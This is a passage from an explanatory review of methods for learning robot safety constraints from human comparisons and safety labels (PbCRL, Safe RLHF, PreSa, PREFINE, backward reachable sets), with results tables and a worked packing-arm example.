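| 0.1 | 24.79 / 27.46 | 3.81 / 40.26 |
| 1 | 23.41 / 18.50 | 3.20 / 34.86 |
| 2 | 22.51 / 16.49 | 2.96 / 30.91 |

A width of 1 brings the cost just under the limit in both tasks. The shared value is encouraging, but the researchers could check that it worked only because they had the true cost. A company with only human labels could not fill in the second number of each entry.

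Lowering the limit is a simpler remedy. When the researchers trained the standard model on Goal with limits of 18, 15 and 10 instead of 20, its true cost fell, but they report that it balanced reward and safety less well than PbCRL. They also object that a company can't choose a sensible reduction when the true limit is only implicit in people's labels. This objection is fair, but it also applies to choosing the initial width of the dead zone.

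### Two rounds of labels

PbCRL does adjust the width, δ, in the second of its two training stages. In the first stage, the cost model learns from stored runs with δ fixed at 1. In the second, the policy trains on the learned cost, and the evaluator occasionally labels a small batch of its new runs. The algorithm then changes δ to bring the share of runs with a learned cost above 0 closer to the share that the evaluator marked unsafe.

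This calibration corrects a model that classifies too many or too few runs as unsafe. It would not have helped with the ten deliveries, because the supervisor marks one in ten unsafe and the faulty model also puts one in ten above the limit. The percentages match even though the learned average is 17 too low, since the violation rate measures only how often runs exceed the limit, not how far they exceed it.

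The second stage still helped in the experiments. With stored data alone, the true cost was 22.70 on Goal and 37.48 on Push, both over the limit. Adding the second stage lowered it to 18.50 and 34.86. That stage used only 2,000 of the 20,000 queries, and the rest were about stored runs. A supervisor therefore doesn't have to be available throughout training, but still has to watch a lot of runs. If each query means comparing two 50-second runs, 20,000 queries take about 556 hours, or 14 working weeks.

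The stored runs came from a PPO-Lagrangian agent, which in this paper trains on the true cost. Such an agent probably spends much of its time near the limit, where labels are most informative. A company trying to learn the cost doesn't have an agent like this and would need to collect its first runs another way.

PbCRL also includes a term that rewards the cost model for giving different runs different costs. If all runs had nearly the same learned cost, the policy would have little indication of which behaviour to avoid. The cost gradient, which is used to update the policy, is a covariance between a run's cost and a measure of how the policy's parameters affect that run's probability. The variance of each quantity limits their covariance, so the gradient must be small when costs vary little. A large variance in cost allows a large gradient but doesn't guarantee one. The term divides the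 variance in cost by the uncertainty of the comparison labels, so it rewards variation less when the labels are less informative.

On Goal, this term mainly made training faster and improved the reward. Halfway through training, the true cost was 18.4 with the term and 24.8 without it. By the end, both versions had a cost of about 18.5, but the version with the term had a reward of 23.4, compared with 20.7 for the other. Increasing the term's weight tenfold cut the final reward to 6.5.

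Li and colleagues also prove that PbCRL converges to a policy that is locally optimal under the learned constraint. This does not guarantee safety if the learned costs are wrong. The proof also assumes that the cost model adapts faster than the policy, but in practice PbCRL updates its cost model much less often than its policy.

### Safer policies from a less accurate model

The experiments compare PbCRL with RLSF and with a standard Bradley-Terry cost model that the researchers adapted from earlier work on language models. PPO-Lagrangian with the true cost is again the reference. The first six tasks are from Safety-Gymnasium, where Humanoid is a two-legged robot with a speed limit. In the last two, a simulated car has to get past a blocked road or change lanes on a highway. Each entry gives the reward, then the true cost, averaged over five training runs.

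| Task (limit) | True cost known | Standard model | PbCRL | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal (20) | 23.50 / 20.70 | 24.26 / 26.97 | 23.41 / 18.50 | 5.78 / 8.20 |
| Push (35) | 4.77 / 36.17 | 4.09 / 41.85 | 3.20 / 34.86 | 1.07 / 20.05 |
| Button (40) | 8.96 / 38.25 | 9.01 / 50.78 | 8.73 / 37.51 | −2.01 / 4.26 |
| HalfCheetah (5) | 2,619 / 4.82 | 2,494 / 5.58 | 2,367 / 4.66 | 2,084 / 3.26 |
| Walker2d (5) | 3,057 / 4.88 | 2,807 / 4.91 | 2,659 / 4.62 | 2,415 / 3.66 |
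| Humanoid (5) | 5,876 / 5.03 | 5,948 / 5.89 | 5,247 / 4.85 | 4,816 / 4.05 |
| Blocked road (0.1) | 39.1 / 0.05 | 38.5 / 0.12 | 36.4 / 0.07 | 31.8 / 0.05 |
| Lane change (0.1) | 51.6 / 0.01 | 51.5 / 0.14 | 51.4 / 0.08 | 44.9 / 0.06 |

The standard model exceeded the limit in seven of the eight tasks, by 35% on Goal and 27% on Button. PbCRL's average was within the limit in all eight. In exchange, it got less reward than the standard model in every task, though the difference was small on Goal, Button and the lane change. Individual policies can still exceed the limit when the average is within it. On Push, PbCRL's average was only 0.14 below the limit with a spread of 3.13, so at least one of the five trained policies must have exceeded it.

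Button provides the best evidence that labeling runs correctly is not enough to produce a safe policy. The standard model classified 82% of runs correctly as safe or unsafe, compared with 80% for PbCRL, yet the policy trained on it had a true cost of 50.78, compared with 37.51 for PbCRL. Both policies ended with a *learned* cost very close to their limit of 0, so the fault lay in the constraint the standard model had learned, not in the multiplier. Anybody who compared the two cost models on held-out labels, as researchers commonly do with reward models, would have chosen the one that produced the more dangerous policy.

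The researchers also used the 2-Wasserstein distance to measure how far each learned cost distribution was from the true one. This distance reflects how far the values of one distribution would have to move to turn it into the other. On Goal, it was 16.8 for PbCRL, 42.7 for the standard model and 68.1 for RLSF, and the order was the same on Push and Button. In each case, the method with the smaller distance trained policies whose cost ended closer to the limit. This supports the explanation that the distribution's shape is what matters.

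The blocked-road task doesn't fit this explanation. The distances were almost the same, 5.9 for PbCRL and 6.0 for the standard model, but PbCRL's policy had a cost of 0.07 and the standard model's had a cost of 0.12. Something other than the overall shape must have contributed, perhaps the other parts of PbCRL or errors in the few situations the final policy visits most.

RLSF's collapse on the three obstacle tasks needs a separate explanation. On Goal it earned 5.78, whereas Chirra and colleagues had reported 24.65 with a limit of 40 and a label for every step. The higher limit made the task easier, but the labels probably mattered more, since Li and colleagues attribute RLSF's poor results to labels on whole trajectories. RLSF's learned cost on Goal averaged 89.52 when the true cost was 8.20. The learned cost stayed far above the limit, so the multiplier kept pushing the robot to be more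 careful.

Giving competing methods the same kind of feedback is reasonable, and RLSF had the advantage of being given the true limit. The table therefore confirms a known weakness of RLSF, but it doesn't show how PbCRL would compare with RLSF if an evaluator labelled every step.

The limits in the table differ from task to task because the researchers wanted each to be demanding but achievable. When they used a limit of 20 for all six robot tasks, every method earned very little reward on Push and Button. The standard model still went over the limit in all six, with costs between 20.43 and 28.21, so its overshoot doesn't depend on setting the limits task by task.

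### When some answers are wrong

The paper lists its assumption of error-free feedback as a limitation, but its appendix reports how the learned cost distribution changes when some comparison labels are wrong. The table gives the learned distribution's distance from the true one on Goal.

| Wrong labels | PbCRL | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.8 | 42.7 |
| 5% | 24.5 | 53.4 |
| 10% | 36.8 | 60.1 |
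| 30% | 82.8 | 79.6 |

PbCRL stays ahead with up to 10% wrong labels, and the researchers conclude that the dead zone tolerates moderate errors. But its distance from the true costs more than doubles between 0% and 10%, reaching 36.8. That is nearly as far as the 38.9 for the version with no dead zone and perfect labels, whose policy had a true cost of 28.05. If a similar distance leads to a similar policy, one wrong label in ten would cancel most of the dead zone's benefit. This remains a guess, because the researchers don't report the costs of policies trained on the noisy labels in the appendix.

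Real mistakes are also unlikely to be spread evenly across comparisons. A tired supervisor will rarely rank a crash as safer than a gentle delivery, but may often misrank two runs that both came fairly close to the co-worker's hands.

A company could avoid having to learn the size of each risk by limiting how *often* deliveries are unsafe, as TraCeS does, instead of limiting their average cost. Safety labels would then be enough, and in the example the relevant number would be one in ten. But a delivery with a cost of 21 would count the same as one with a cost of 200. The company could also show the supervisor ten deliveries and ask whether the whole batch was acceptable. The severity of the worst delivery would then affect the answer, but the supervisor would have to watch all ten.

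### What the multiplier needs to know

Liu, Kline and Wei (2026), in *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show the point in training at which comparisons are no longer enough. Their motivation is language models that should be both helpful and harmless. They require a harmlessness score to stay above a minimum, which is mathematically the same as keeping a cost below a limit. Their algorithms calculate each update directly from people's answers, without fitting a reward model or a cost model.

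Applied to the packing arm, a round of the first algorithm has two parts. The first improves the policy:

1. For every state and every possible action, the arm makes two runs from that state. One begins with the chosen action, and in the other the policy chooses for itself.
2. A group of evaluators votes on which run did the task better and which was safer.
3. The algorithm converts each vote into a gap. If 73 out of 100 evaluators prefer one run, the Bradley-Terry formula in reverse gives a gap of about 1.
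4. The policy becomes more likely to take actions that come out ahead on reward plus λ times safety.

This calculation uses only the differences between runs' safety scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change the result. Comparisons are therefore enough for this part, which is all that ordinary reward learning involves.

The second part updates the multiplier λ. This update depends on how far the policy's average safety is above or below the required level. Adding 100 to every score would change this distance but not the comparisons between the arm's own runs, so those comparisons can't provide it. Evaluators instead watch single runs and vote on whether each one was acceptable. If 50% vote that it was, the run is exactly on the limit, and if 73% do, it is 1 unit on the safe side. As in PbCRL, this amounts to comparing each run with an imaginary one that lies on the limit.

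The absolute question fixes the zero point, but large distances from it are still hard to measure. With 256 evaluators, the most lopsided vote short of unanimity is 255 to 1, which corresponds to a distance of about 5.5. A unanimous vote would give an infinite distance, so the algorithm substitutes the largest possible distance. Nine of the ten deliveries are 15 below the limit and one is 180 above it. All ten votes would almost certainly be unanimous, so every delivery would get the same maximum distance, nine on the safe side and one on the unsafe side. The average would again wrongly put the policy well within the limit.

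Liu and colleagues prove that their algorithm nevertheless converges if there are enough evaluators. After T rounds, with M evaluators for each question and runs of H steps, the average shortfall in reward and the average violation of the limit are both at most proportional to

1/√T + L × √(log M / M) + γ^H / (1 − γ)

The first term is the error from stopping after a finite number of rounds. The last is the error from cutting runs off early, and it shrinks quickly as the runs get longer (γ is the discount factor). The middle term is the error from asking a limited number of people. L measures how much a small error in the vote can distort the gap calculated from it. For the Bradley-Terry formula, L is about 5 if the gaps never exceed 1, but about 22,000 if they can reach 10. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the rare, very dangerous runs that PbCRL was designed to handle.

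Halving the total error takes four times as many rounds and slightly more than four times as many evaluators per question, so it takes more than 16 times as many answers in total. The bound on violations applies to the average over all rounds, so a cautious policy in one round can offset a dangerous one in another. The bound therefore doesn't ensure that the arm is safe during training or that any particular policy is safe.

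The second algorithm needs fewer comparisons per round. It changes the policy slightly in a random direction, and evaluators compare a run of the changed policy with a run of the current one. But its error shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1 divided by the fourth root of T, and grows with the number of states and actions.

Both proofs require that number to be finite, which rules out continuous control. Dividing the range of each joint into ten positions would give a seven-joint arm ten million states, before counting its speeds or the position of the co-worker. The first algorithm would have to start runs from each of them, including those in which the gripper is already touching somebody's hand. The proofs also assume that some policy stays strictly within the safety limit and that the formulas linking safety to votes are known.

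The experiment's problem has only ten states and four actions. Even so, if the first algorithm makes one pair of runs per state and action, each round requires 5,120 comparison answers from 64 evaluators, plus 64 yes-or-no answers for the multiplier. Increasing the number of evaluators from 16 to 64 clearly improved the reward, but increasing it to 256 added little. The number of evaluators hardly affected how much the limit was violated. The second algorithm learned much more slowly and did markedly worse with 16 evaluators. A script produced all the votes using the same formulas that the algorithms reverse, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when people's votes follow a different pattern.

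## Learning a safe policy from stored data: PreSa and PREFINE

A chatbot can avoid helping with crimes by refusing every question, but then it is useless. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) therefore maximised a reward under a safety limit. Crowdworkers labelled each answer safe or harmful, where "safe" meant no risk in any of 14 categories, such as hate speech and financial crime. They then ranked answers to the same question twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings were used to train a reward model. The harmlessness rankings and safety labels were used to train a cost model to score harmful answers above 0 and harmless ones below. The chatbot was then trained to maximise the reward, while a multiplier pushed the average cost under a limit.

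The team repeated this cycle three times with new answers and labels. The share of harmful answers to test questions fell from 53% to 2.5%, and evaluators also rated the answers as more helpful. The team also tried seven fixed weights on cost, but none balanced the two goals as well as the multiplier did. The safety labels were essential, because a cost model trained on rankings alone classified only 55% of answers correctly as safe or harmful, little better than guessing.

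### One answer and a thousand movements

Dai and colleagues score each answer once, when it is complete, and their method handles only one exchange at a time, so the cost model can make only one error per answer. A robot's cost model estimates the cost of every step, and training adds up the estimates. If each estimate is 0.02 too low, the total for a run of 1,000 steps is 20 too low, which equals the entire cost limit in some obstacle tasks. In those tasks, the arm could have a true cost of 35 but a learned cost of 15, which is under the limit.

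Such small errors matter only if most of them are in the same direction. Independent errors that were as likely to be too high as too low would largely cancel, and the total would typically be off by about 0.6 (0.02 times the square root of 1,000). But training makes the errors less likely to cancel, because the policy can earn more reward by moving into states where the model underestimates the cost.

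Each movement also affects the next. If the arm swings a centimetre too far, its next decision starts from a slightly different position, and the error may grow. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) studies this effect. Errors grow at most polynomially with the number of steps when choices are discrete, such as the words of an answer. But the paper constructs problems with continuous actions in which the error of any smooth policy learned from an expert's recordings grows at least in proportion to 1.05^H, where H is the number of steps, until it reaches a ceiling. After 100 steps, that factor is about 130.

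In their examples, any disturbance dies out if the robot does nothing. But the recordings fit two different versions of the robot's physics, and a policy that copies the expert closely is unstable in at least one of them. It is impossible to tell from the recordings which version is real.

This is a worst case, and the packing arm may do better. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain imitation avoids the problem if the expert's recordings are varied enough and the expert corrects disturbances. But the worst case applies to every method that learns only from an expert's recordings and produces a smooth policy with a fixed amount of randomness, whether or not the method uses reward and cost models.

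### How PreSa turns labels into a policy

Gong and colleagues argue that accumulating errors make Safe RLHF poorly suited to robots. Their method, PreSa (short for "preference and safety alignment"), learns neither a reward model nor a cost model. It works *offline*, learning only from stored recordings. A company with months of recordings from the packing bench could use it without having a partly trained arm practise near people.

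The recordings come in pairs of segments. For each pair, a person chooses the segment in which the robot did the task better, then labels each segment as safe or unsafe, without having to decide which was safer.

Training starts with plain imitation of all the segments, good and bad. This produces a *reference policy*, which stays fixed while a copy of it continues to learn. PreSa scores a segment by how much more likely the new policy is than the reference policy to take the recorded actions:

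score of a segment = sum over its steps of log (probability under new policy ÷ probability under reference policy)

The software uses the negative squared distance between the policy's action and the recorded action as the log-probability. Suppose the recorded arm moved a joint at a speed of 0.5, the reference policy would have chosen 0.3, and the new policy chooses 0.4. The step scores 0.2² − 0.1² = 0.03. If the new policy chose 0.1 instead, the step would score 0.2² − 0.4² = −0.12. The score is positive when the new policy's action is closer to the recorded action than the reference policy's is, and negative when it is farther away.

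The *preference loss* puts these scores into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of total rewards. Training then makes the actions in the better segment more likely and those in the worse segment less likely. The idea comes from an earlier method called contrastive preference learning, and it relies on a mathematical result about policies that maximise reward minus a penalty for departing from the reference policy. For the best such policy, the logarithm in the score is proportional to the action's *advantage*, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average choice in that state. The policy network can therefore also serve as the reward model.

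The *safety loss* compares a segment's score with the average score z of all the stored segments. If y is 1 for a safe segment and −1 for an unsafe one, then

P(correct label) = 1 / (1 + exp(−y × (score − z)))

If the average score is 1, a segment that scores 3 has a 0.88 probability of being labeled "safe" and a 0.12 probability of being labeled "unsafe". To raise the probability of each segment's actual label, training has to make the actions in safe segments more likely than average and those in unsafe segments less likely.

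Gong and colleagues use this formula to define a *feasible set*, which contains every policy that gives each segment's correct label a probability of at least δ. They set δ to 0.95 or 0.9 in most of their tests. They want the policy in this set with the lowest preference loss. During training, however, PreSa requires only that the average probability reach δ. A policy that gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 for 96% of segments and 0 for the other 4% would still pass with δ at 0.95, even if those 4% contained the worst collisions.

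A multiplier ν joins the two losses:

total loss = preference loss + ν × (δ − average probability of the correct label)

Training adjusts this multiplier using recordings instead of new runs, so no robot has to exceed a limit for it to rise, which is an advantage over PPO-Lagrangian. The drawback is that δ sets how well the policy must separate safe recordings from unsafe ones, rather than limiting cost directly, and the formula doesn't convert a δ of 0.95 into a number of collisions.

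### Results on 38 simulated tasks

The recordings came from a public collection that Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) describe in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. It contains more than 75,000 runs from 38 tasks. Of these tasks, 21 come from Safety-Gymnasium (the "SafetyGym" tasks), eight from BulletGym (a similar suite with shorter runs) and nine from the driving simulator MetaDrive. The collection's creators divide each policy's cost by the limit, so a normalised cost of 1 is at the limit. They also rescale rewards so that 0 is the lowest return recorded for a task and 1 is the highest.

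For each task, Gong and colleagues drew 10,000 pairs of segments, which a script labelled using the true rewards and costs. The script scaled the safety limit to each segment's length. With a limit of 20 for 1,000 steps, a 64-step segment may have a cost of at most 1.28, so two unsafe steps make it unsafe. This is stricter than the original limit, because a run with one ten-step contact would stay within the limit of 20 but contain an unsafe segment.

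The researchers adapted Safe RLHF by training reward and cost models on the simulated feedback and passing them to the constrained decision transformer (CDT). CDT is a network that imitates stored runs and takes the desired reward and cost as inputs. The table also shows results for CDT with the true rewards and costs, and for plain imitation of the runs that stayed within the limit. Each entry gives the normalised reward, then the normalised cost.

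| Tasks | CDT, true costs | Safe RLHF | PreSa | Imitating safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGym, 10 selected | 0.52 / 1.24 | 0.24 / 1.50 | 0.22 / 0.78 | 0.27 / 0.63 |
| SafetyGym, all 21 | 0.54 / 1.06 | 0.32 / 1.70 | 0.25 / 1.23 | 0.34 / 0.75 |
| BulletGym, 4 selected | 0.61 / 1.00 | 0.53 / 1.71 | 0.28 / 0.29 | 0.41 / 0.86 |
| BulletGym, all 8 | 0.68 / 1.04 | 0.59 / 1.49 | 0.41 / 0.81 | 0.52 / 0.82 |
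| MetaDrive, all 9 | 0.42 / 0.80 | 0.37 / 1.25 | 0.32 / 0.51 | 0.18 / 0.58 |

The paper's main text reports the selected tasks, where PreSa's average cost was 0.78 in SafetyGym and 0.29 in BulletGym, compared with 1.50 and 1.71 for Safe RLHF. This selection makes PreSa look safer than it was, because it leaves out the four tasks where PreSa's costs were highest: Hopper (5.89), HalfCheetah (4.11), AntCircle (3.78) and CarCircle1 (2.86). Over all 21 SafetyGym tasks, PreSa's average cost was 23% above the limit.

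PreSa was still much safer than Safe RLHF. It exceeded the limit in seven of the 38 tasks, compared with 26 for Safe RLHF. The seven were the four tasks above, Swimmer, and both Button tasks with the car. The added safety lowered PreSa's reward in BulletGym to about half that of Safe RLHF on the selected tasks. In CarCircle1, PreSa also failed at the task itself, with a reward of −0.26.

The first two columns compare CDT using true rewards and costs with CDT using learned ones. Switching to the learned ones raised the average cost from 1.06 to 1.70 in SafetyGym, from 1.04 to 1.49 in BulletGym and from 0.80 to 1.25 in MetaDrive. This supports the argument against learning the reward and cost models separately. It doesn't show that the errors grow with the length of the run, which would require testing the same task at several lengths.

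The comparison least favorable to PreSa is with plain imitation of safe runs, shown in the last column. Gong and colleagues group imitation with the methods that know the true costs, but it needs only one yes-or-no label per run. It exceeded the limit in seven tasks, the same number as PreSa, and earned more reward in both SafetyGym and BulletGym. The collection holds about 2,000 runs per task, so imitation would need about 2,000 labels, compared with PreSa's 10,000 comparisons and 20,000 safety labels. PreSa did clearly better only in MetaDrive, where imitation earned little reward.

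PreSa may not need that much feedback. In BulletGym, its average cost was 0.84 with 2,000 pairs and 1.09 with 500. To test the effect of mistakes, the researchers flipped some of the answers in four BulletGym tasks. With 30% of the comparisons wrong, all four policies stayed within the limit, although one earned only a third of its original reward. With 20% of the safety labels wrong, one policy exceeded the limit, and with 30% wrong, two did. A company with little time to check answers should therefore check the safety labels first.

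Choosing the settings is harder. Gong and colleagues varied δ and three other settings one at a time and describe PreSa as robust to most of these changes. But on the eight BulletGym tasks, all 13 alternative values gave average costs above the limit, from 1.19 to 2.83. Stricter values of δ gave lower costs, so the effect of adjusting it is predictable in direction. The other three settings show no such pattern, so tuning them would again require the true cost.

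Methods that learn from stored runs can also keep the cost model. In *SafeMIL*, Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026) learn a cost for each state and action from whole runs that somebody has marked as undesirable. They report that their policies satisfy the cost constraints without losing reward.

### People judging simulated driving

Gong and colleagues also tested PreSa with human feedback in a driving simulator. A car had to cross an intersection in one task and make a U-turn in the other, each time as quickly as possible without hitting other cars. People watched pairs of segments and answered three questions in separate sessions: which segment did the task better, whether each was safe, and which was better overall.

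The researchers trained PreSa on the answers to the first two questions. For comparison, they trained a policy on the overall preferences with contrastive preference learning, to test the case for one overall reward. They also trained a policy with the adapted Safe RLHF. People then judged the policies without knowing which method had produced each run.

| Task | PreSa, safe runs | Overall preferences, safe runs | Safe RLHF, safe runs |
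|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 87% | 80% | 70% |
| U-turn | 83% | 73% | 55% |
| Average | 85% | 77% | 63% |

Evaluators also judged PreSa best at doing the tasks. But the study was small. The researchers evaluated ten runs per method across three training runs, and they don't report how many people gave feedback or how many pairs those people labelled. Even if that means ten runs for each training run and task, or 60 per method, the gap between 85% and 77% would be 51 safe runs against 46, which chance could easily produce. The gap between PreSa and Safe RLHF is harder to attribute to chance.

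PreSa's advantage may also come partly from having more feedback. For each pair, it received one comparison and two safety labels, while the overall-preference policy received only one answer. A fairer test would give both methods the same number of answers, or the same amount of the labellers' time.

The work on chatbots provides better evidence for asking about safety separately. Pairs of crowdworkers in Dai and colleagues' study agreed 61.7% of the time when asked for one overall ranking, compared with 69.0% when ranking helpfulness alone and 66.5% when ranking safety alone. Training on the overall rankings made the chatbot more helpful but improved its harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF, which trains on separate rankings.

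### What the safety lemma covers

The paper includes a lemma that its researchers offer as a reason to trust the trained policy. Let F̂ be the average probability of the correct safety label over N stored segments, and let F be the average over all the segments that the same source could produce. With a confidence of 1 − τ, the two differ by at most

2 × Rademacher complexity + √(ln(2/τ) / 2N)

With 20,000 segments and 95% confidence, the second term is only about 0.01. Gong and colleagues don't calculate the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the policy network could fit random labels. If the network were flexible enough to fit almost any labels, this term would approach 1, and the bound would be useless because F and F̂ both lie between 0 and 1 anyway.

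A small complexity doesn't justify Gong and colleagues' conclusion that a policy that appears safe on the stored data will, with high confidence, remain safe in use. F is an average over segments from the source of the stored data, not segments the new policy produces. Once the new policy controls the arm, its own actions determine which states come next.

Two policies could choose the same actions in every state that the stored data could contain, but differ in other states, where one stops the arm and the other swings it at full speed. Both have the same F and F̂, so the lemma applies equally to both. If a slightly higher lift gradually takes the arm into a position that no recording contains, only the policy that stops the arm is safe.

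Researchers in offline learning call this problem *distribution shift*. *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (2025) names it as one of the field's two main obstacles and describes two common remedies, keeping the new policy close to the policy that produced the data and penalising unfamiliar actions. PreSa discourages large departures by comparing the new policy with a reference policy. The lemma helps to decide whether more recordings of the same kind would change the safety score, but it doesn't measure how far the new policy drifts.

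### PREFINE: repairing a policy that already works

A company may already have a policy that makes a robot arm pack quickly but pass too close to people. *PREFINE* (Verma, Kulur and colleagues, 2026) starts with this kind of policy and adjusts it using 100 safe runs and 20 unsafe ones. It uses few unsafe runs because dangerous recordings are hard to collect.

PREFINE adapts direct preference optimisation, a standard way to train chatbots from pairs of answers to the same question. Robot recordings rarely provide such pairs, because two runs almost never pass through exactly the same state. PREFINE therefore takes a recorded state and asks the current policy for an alternative action:

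1. In a safe run, the recorded action counts as the better one and the policy's own action as the worse one.
2. In an unsafe run, the policy's own action counts as the better one and the recorded action as the worse one.
3. Training makes the better action more likely relative to the worse one, compared with the original policy.
4. An extra term makes the policy imitate the recorded actions from the safe runs.

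Suppose that in a safe run the arm slowed to 0.2 m/s as the co-worker reached for a box, and the current policy would move it at 0.6 m/s. Training shifts the policy towards 0.2 m/s. If the arm moved at 0.8 m/s at a similar moment in an unsafe run, and the policy would move it at 0.5 m/s, training shifts the policy away from 0.8 m/s. Training uses no cost model or multiplier, and the safety limit affects only which recordings are labelled safe or unsafe. If the adjusted policy still exceeds the limit, training therefore doesn't correct it more strongly.

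Verma and colleagues tested the method on 12 tasks from the same collection of recordings and report that it reduced constraint violations and catastrophic failures by 60% to 92%. The table shows their results for seven of the tasks, along with the results from the PreSa paper. Each entry gives the normalised reward, then the normalised cost.

| Task | Original policy | After PREFINE | PreSa |
|---|---|---|---|
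| Ant | 0.93 / 8.04 | 0.93 / 0.13 | 0.75 / 0.27 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.99 / 8.01 | 0.86 / 0.15 | 0.71 / 4.11 |
| Hopper | 0.93 / 8.24 | 0.66 / 0.33 | 0.42 / 5.89 |
| Swimmer | 0.94 / 6.34 | 0.62 / 0.36 | 0.39 / 1.96 |
| BallRun | 0.95 / 3.88 | 0.41 / 0.41 | 0.19 / 0.09 |
| DroneRun | 0.84 / 6.77 | 0.57 / 0.42 | 0.16 / 0.33 |
| CarCircle | 0.97 / 4.58 | 0.54 / 1.23 | 0.08 / 0.91 |

The adjusted policies stayed within the limit in all of the 12 tasks except CarCircle. The paper describes the loss of reward as minimal, which is true of Ant but not of BallRun, where the policy lost more than half its reward. Across the 12 tasks, the average reward fell by about a quarter. Some loss was unavoidable because the original policies earned part of their reward by ignoring the limit.

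PREFINE got more reward than PreSa in all seven tasks, but it started with better information. Verma and colleagues used the true costs to find safe runs, then used the true rewards to choose those with high reward. The original policy had also learned from high-reward runs. PreSa had only labels on randomly chosen segments. A company with a hand-written task reward could select high-reward runs the same way, but it would need people to identify the safe ones.

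The extra preference training seems to help when safe runs are scarce. Plain imitation of the 100 safe runs gave a cost of 4.10 in HalfCheetah and 5.22 in Hopper, far above PREFINE's. In Gong and colleagues' tests, where imitation could use every safe run in the collection, the costs were only 0.54 and 0.67. PREFINE's advantage over imitation may therefore shrink when a company has plenty of safe recordings.

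The method's weak point is its assumption about which action is better. As with RLSF's copied labels, the label of a run is often wrong for a single movement. The policy's own proposal may also be safer than the recorded action in a safe run, or more dangerous than the one in an unsafe run. Verma and colleagues found that the share of such pairs with conflicting labels fell from about 70% to 62% in HalfCheetah and from about 54% to 38% in Walker2d during the first 200,000 training steps. Conflicts were more common when they took alternative actions from similar recorded states where possible, at 75% in HalfCheetah and 60% in Walker2d by the end.

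Training sharply reduced the policy's cost, but it should have pushed the policy towards danger if 62% of the pairs really had the worse action marked as better. One explanation is that some of those labels were correct. The paper calls the conflicting labels false, but it also counts a conflict whenever the recorded and proposed actions differ in safety, which would include pairs with the safer action marked as better. The imitation term probably also limits the damage from false labels. When the researchers removed it, the cost fell even further, but the policy quickly lost its ability to do the task. That low cost is weak evidence that the pairs were teaching safety, since a robot can stay under a speed limit by barely moving.

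Verma and colleagues state that their conclusions depend on recordings that cover the states the policy will visit. Their alternative actions don't remove this dependence, because the policy proposes them in recorded states and no robot carries them out. Training therefore never includes the states that would have followed. If the repaired arm takes a new route around the co-worker, the first test of that route will be a real delivery unless the company simulates it beforehand.

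## States that make a later collision unavoidable

When a supervisor watches a recording of a collision, the contact is the obvious moment to mark as unsafe. The arm's mistake came earlier.

Suppose the arm swings towards the co-worker's hand at 1.5 m/s. It travels 0.15 m during its 0.1-second reaction time, then brakes at 3 m/s² over another 1.5² ÷ (2 × 3) = 0.375 m, so it needs 0.525 m to stop. If the arm is carrying a heavy box that halves its deceleration, the braking distance doubles to 0.75 m and the total rises to 0.90 m.

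At 0.70 m from the hand, an arm carrying the light box can still stop in time. An arm carrying the heavy box will hit the hand about 0.6 seconds later, at nearly 0.8 m/s, even if it starts to react immediately (unless it can swerve or the co-worker moves away). At twenty steps a second, there are about twelve steps in which the arm hasn't touched the hand but can no longer stop in time. A script that labels contact gives each of these steps a cost of 0.

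### The failure set and the backward reachable set

In control engineering, the *failure set* contains the states in which the failure has already happened, here those in which the arm touches the hand. The *backward reachable set*, or backward reachable tube, contains the failure set and every other state from which the robot can no longer guarantee that it will avoid failure.

Formally, a state is safe if some policy keeps the robot out of the failure set forever, whatever disturbances occur. A disturbance is anything the robot doesn't control, such as friction, wind or the co-worker's next movement. All states that aren't safe belong to the backward reachable set.

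Unlike the failure set, which depends only on what counts as an accident, the backward reachable set also depends on the robot's speed, braking and load, and on how fast people may move. The ISO separation distance is calculated from measured values of this kind, but a method that learns from people has to get them from another source.

### What safe demonstrations reveal

*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) examines which of the two sets a robot learns from demonstrations. As in Hugessen and colleagues' work, the learner is given the task reward and infers the constraint from what the expert avoids.

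The first result is that safe demonstrations can't distinguish the set of contact states from its backward reachable set, which contains every state that makes later contact unavoidable. An expert who wants only to avoid contact must also avoid the whole backward reachable set, and so behaves exactly like an expert who set out to avoid that larger set.

The second result is that an idealised learner ends up with the larger set:

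1. The learner trains a policy on the task reward alone, with a bonus for randomness. This policy visits every state at least occasionally.
2. The expert is equally random but never causes an accident. It visits every state outside the backward reachable set occasionally and never enters the set.
3. A classifier learns to tell the two apart. Its best score for a state is the logarithm of (how often the policy visits it ÷ how often the expert does).

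The score is infinite at states the expert never visits and finite elsewhere. The states with an infinite score are therefore exactly the backward reachable set, meaning the states from which a collision can no longer be avoided.

The weak point is the assumption that the expert visits every safe state. A packer who always carries boxes along the same three routes never visits most safe positions, so the classifier would forbid them along with the unsafe ones. Qadri and colleagues note that demonstrations of many tasks reduce this problem because together they cover more states.

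The proof assumes that a collision is certain once the robot enters the backward reachable set. This is true if only the robot moves, but when a co-worker is nearby, the set also includes states where a collision happens only if the co-worker acts in the worst possible way. An expert may swing the arm through these states without a collision because the co-worker happened to stand still. Recordings of such runs would teach the robot that the states are safe.

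In the experiment, a simulated car had to drive around a circular obstacle. The car moves forward at 0.6 units per second by default. An agile version can add or subtract up to 1.5 from this speed, and a sluggish version up to 0.7. A disturbance can push either car at up to 0.6 along each axis. When facing the obstacle, the agile car can reverse at 0.9, which is fast enough to escape the strongest push. The sluggish car can reverse at only 0.1, so the same push carries it into the obstacle.

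The researchers learned a constraint for each car from about 200 demonstrations and compared it with the backward reachable set, which they computed on a grid of eight million states. In their plots, the learned constraints resemble the computed sets. The evidence for this match is mainly visual because, according to the paper's caption, the classification scores compare the constraints with the true obstacle rather than the reachable set. The researchers attribute the remaining errors to parts of the state space that the experts rarely visited.

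Other researchers may have missed the difference because experiments on constraint learning commonly use agile robots. A robot that can stop almost instantly has a backward reachable set barely larger than its failure set.

### Moving a constraint to another load or robot

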